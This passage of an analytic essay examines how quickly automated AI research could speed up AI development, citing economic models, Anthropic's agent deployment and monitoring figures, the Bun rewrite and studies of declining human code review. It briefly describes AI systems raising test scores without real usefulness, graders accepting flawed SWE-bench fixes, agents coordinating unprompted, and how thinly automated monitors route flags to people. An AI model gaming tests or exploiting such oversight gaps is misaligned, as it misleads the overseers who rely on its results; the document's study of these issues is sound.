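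AutomatedCorp's researchers can do all the human tasks, so chips would be the main limit. If chips account for half of spending, Jones's formula gives a maximum speed-up of fourfold. The production function above gives only twofold at the same elasticity because it keeps the number of chips fixed, while a team in Jones's model can buy more chips with the money it saves on salaries.

Jones supports his assumption with examples from research. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics research has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important part of drug design without making the whole process much faster. In both examples machines took over a narrow task, so they are weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp, where AI does all the thinking. Jones expects that superintelligent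 AI could multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

In many other sciences, much of the work is physical. Epoch AI judged that pure reasoning would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. Preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, for instance, require someone in a laboratory. The classification was a guess, and it has little bearing on AI research, which happens mostly on computers. But it is a reason to expect that fast AI researchers would transform software long before medicine.

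Epoch AI also argues that most of AI's economic value will come from sources other than automating research. It estimates that private and public research together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, while output per hour of work grew by 1.9% a year. Much of the rest came from investment in equipment and buildings. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Epoch AI concludes that AI will cause large and visible changes in ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. This follows only if automating research requires most of the skills that other jobs need. An AI company could automate AI research earlier, since that work needs no laboratory and the company already has records of how its staff do it.

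Even then, its AI might be good at little else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems learn what they have a chance to practise, and that most jobs leave no record to practise on. The internet contains vast amounts of working code but hardly any complete records of how people negotiate a treaty or run a company. Simulations can't easily fill the gap, because whoever builds one would need to know in advance what customers and opponents will do. AIs doing research in a data centre could therefore raise their test scores without becoming more useful outside it. Reed notes, for example, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

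Reed admits that parts of his case are speculative. It is also about general superintelligence, so it could be correct even if AutomatedCorp improved its algorithms 20 times faster. An AI that learned quickly from little data would need much less practice in each new field, but Reed doubts that researchers could develop one without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training could make the work of AI researchers more alike than the work of different people. It is mainly concerned with safety research, where nobody can easily check the results. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this could matter. If n copies estimate the same quantity and the errors of any two have a correlation c, their average is only as accurate as the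 average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, the combined opinion of 200,000 copies is worth that of ten independent researchers. The loss is smaller when copies work on different problems, but a blind spot they all share could still lead them all to overlook the same idea. Greenblatt and Lifland simply assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem.

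### Why experts disagree, and what could settle it

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed automated AI research. Greenblatt co-wrote the report. Participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would unfold.

Those who expected rapid progress thought that AI would take over more and more of the work, and that each improvement would help it overcome the remaining obstacles. But progress could slow down even after almost all the work was automated, if each improvement led to too few further ones. AI might be unable to do some tasks at all, such as choosing new research directions or running data centres, and progress could then go no faster than people did them. Human researchers might also keep finding new kinds of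 work that AI could not yet do, so that research would speed up but still need them.

Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away unfavourable results. They give the example of AI models struggling to use a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement. The optimists have done better on this example so far, since the best score on the computer-use test OSWorld roughly tripled during 2025. But sceptics can reply that AI first automates the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so fast progress on those tasks is weak evidence about the rest.

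One experiment proposed in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* would test the assumptions more directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. If a company gave some teams a tenth of the usual number of chips, the production function above implies that their output would fall about threefold with an elasticity of 1 and more than fivefold with an elasticity of 0.5. With a hundredth of the chips, output would fall tenfold or 50-fold, a difference much easier to detect. Even that shortage would be mild compared with AutomatedCorp's, where each researcher has 2,500 times fewer chips than at NormalCorp.

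## What large groups of AI agents have done so far

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's researchers and engineers use most. Deployments like this can partly test the thought experiments about huge AI workforces, because they show how well agents divide up work and whether people can keep checking it. No company has shown that it has an AI as good as the world's best researchers, so these deployments can't show what 200,000 copies of one would achieve.

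### What Anthropic means by "leads"

The figure of 30,000 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used in this estimate. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5.

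Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that letting AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the models overrate Claude by about the same amount every month, the increase since February is more believable than the 26% figure.

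The index reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Ghaffary called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But if Claude took over a task and needed as long as a person had, its share would rise and research would go no faster. Staff may also give agents extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

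Anthropic's oversight figures are more informative about what happens when agents vastly outnumber people. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews records of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one or two million this way.

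Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Toner and colleagues note that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would track the automation of AI research more directly, because benchmark scores may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over.

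### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude to move its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features.

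The job cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. At $50 to $100 an hour, a year's work by four engineers would cost $400,000 to $800,000. If Sumner's estimate is right, the agents finished about 33 times sooner than the team would have. This is near the 50-fold speed in the thought experiment about three companies, but the speedup came mainly from many agents working in parallel.

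Sumner used about 50 workflows, scripts that start agents and pass work between them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the steps. For the main stage, he assigned 16 agents to each of four separate copies of the code and barred them from running slow commands. Every change had to pass two reviews by other agents looking for faults. The 64 agents translated the whole program in about two days, at roughly three lines per agent per minute. None of the translated code would compile into a working program at first, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours.

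Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows. He read their output, and when he found a problem, he told Claude to change the workflow that had caused it. He could supervise 64 agents alone because he was correcting the process instead of each piece of code.

Nobody could have read all the code in that time. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read a million new lines. Sumner relied partly on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices.

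Few jobs suit agents as well as this one, because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, the tests already existed, and agents could translate different files without consulting one another much. Anthropic says that its developers, each working alone with Claude, converted ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines within a month. Bun's conversion was therefore probably not an exception, but these packages were also conversions of existing code, and the claim comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

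Sumner planned the division of labour himself, but agents don't always need a person to do this. METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated without anyone asking them to.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

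| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The developers reached 2.09 times their earlier output, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, though they think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The gain was 44% in codebases started since 2022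 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

The typical pull request grew, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer who submitted work, or about $19 per pull request, so the AI cost much less than the engineers.

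Reviewing became the harder part. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold. The company let AI do much of the reviewing. If it had kept its old standard, review would have limited output.

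So far, this has not caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were not especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. However, these measures miss faults that surface later and code that will be hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have large AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors who ran fleets of agents. It was already only about 50% for these contributors before they used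 agents, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from developers who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. The reverse was true for human-only work.

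Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test the software and persuade people to use it.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembled the old.

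For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, computing power for experiments and access to the internet. It could also hand work to other agents. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. One paper scored two out of six and the other scored one, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Before seeing any results, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

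The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. They started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of trying another approach.

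One agent spent just over a third of its budget for using Claude and the other about 40%, so more copies alone would probably not have helped either of them much. A thousand agents could try different approaches, but something would then have to pick out the good papers. AI reviewers might be able to do that. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised poor work or rejected everything.

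Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but companies have released stronger models since. AI papers have done better in blind review, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. For example, one passed the threshold for a conference workshop in 2025. But a developer can easily generate and submit many papers, then report only the successes.

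Agents do much better when they can measure their progress with a score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on training a strong model with help from a weaker one. The strong model learns less this way than from correct answers, and the aim was to close that gap. Nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of it, while two human researchers had closed 23%. Winsome Marketing reports that, according to Anthropic, the findings did not carry over cleanly to models of the size companies use.

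The agents in these experiments had much of the engineering skill of the AI workers imagined in the three-company thought experiment, but far too little of their judgment. The agents' failures are evidence that such workers did not exist in mid-2026, but not evidence of how much such workers would achieve.

### Whether AI research has sped up

Tom's Hardware reports that a typical Anthropic engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a regular test of how much faster Claude can make training code run, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI reproduced about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later.

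None of this means that research is eight or 52 times faster. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures would fit this formula if coding made up about 36% of the work of releasing software. Coding 2.8 times as fast would then speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.3. Coding eight times as fast would speed it up by a factor of about 1.5, and even infinitely fast coding would speed it up by less than 1.6. The true share at an AI company is unknown and may be quite different, but the calculation shows how a large increase in code can have a modest effect on research.

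This fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which it reported in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Epoch AI's index rose at about its usual rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, although this would not yet reflect much of the work Claude took over after February.

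OpenAI is more optimistic about its own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully, more than half had needed human intervention.

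People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so researchers' own reports of this are unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its employees' estimates of their productivity gains are too high.

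A modest speed-up could still matter if it fed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would happen. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their model, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if

a + b × c > 1

The variable a is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which is usually well below 1 because the easiest discoveries come first. The variable c is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities, and b is the effect of those abilities on finding further improvements. If a is 0.5 and b and c are both 0.6, the total, a + bc, is 0.86 and progress slows. If b and c both rise to 0.8, the total is 1.14 and progress accelerates.

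Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from real data. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the first coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9% per point, so they concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". Over 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent rate, research would become 3.6 times as productive at 9% per point, compared with about eight times at 15%.

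The 9% figure relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity. If the reported gains are too high, as Anthropic thinks its own employees' are, the true feedback is weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

If AI starts driving its own improvement, this might be hard to see at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When it is above 1, an improvement in one generation of AI leads to a larger one in the next. After four generations, a 1% improvement would grow to only about 1.2% if the number were 1.05, and shrink to about 0.8% if it were 0.95. Ordinary differences between models would easily hide such a small gap. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, for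 example because companies are buying more chips, so the pace alone isn't enough to tell whether AI is driving its own improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues list useful measurements that companies could publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
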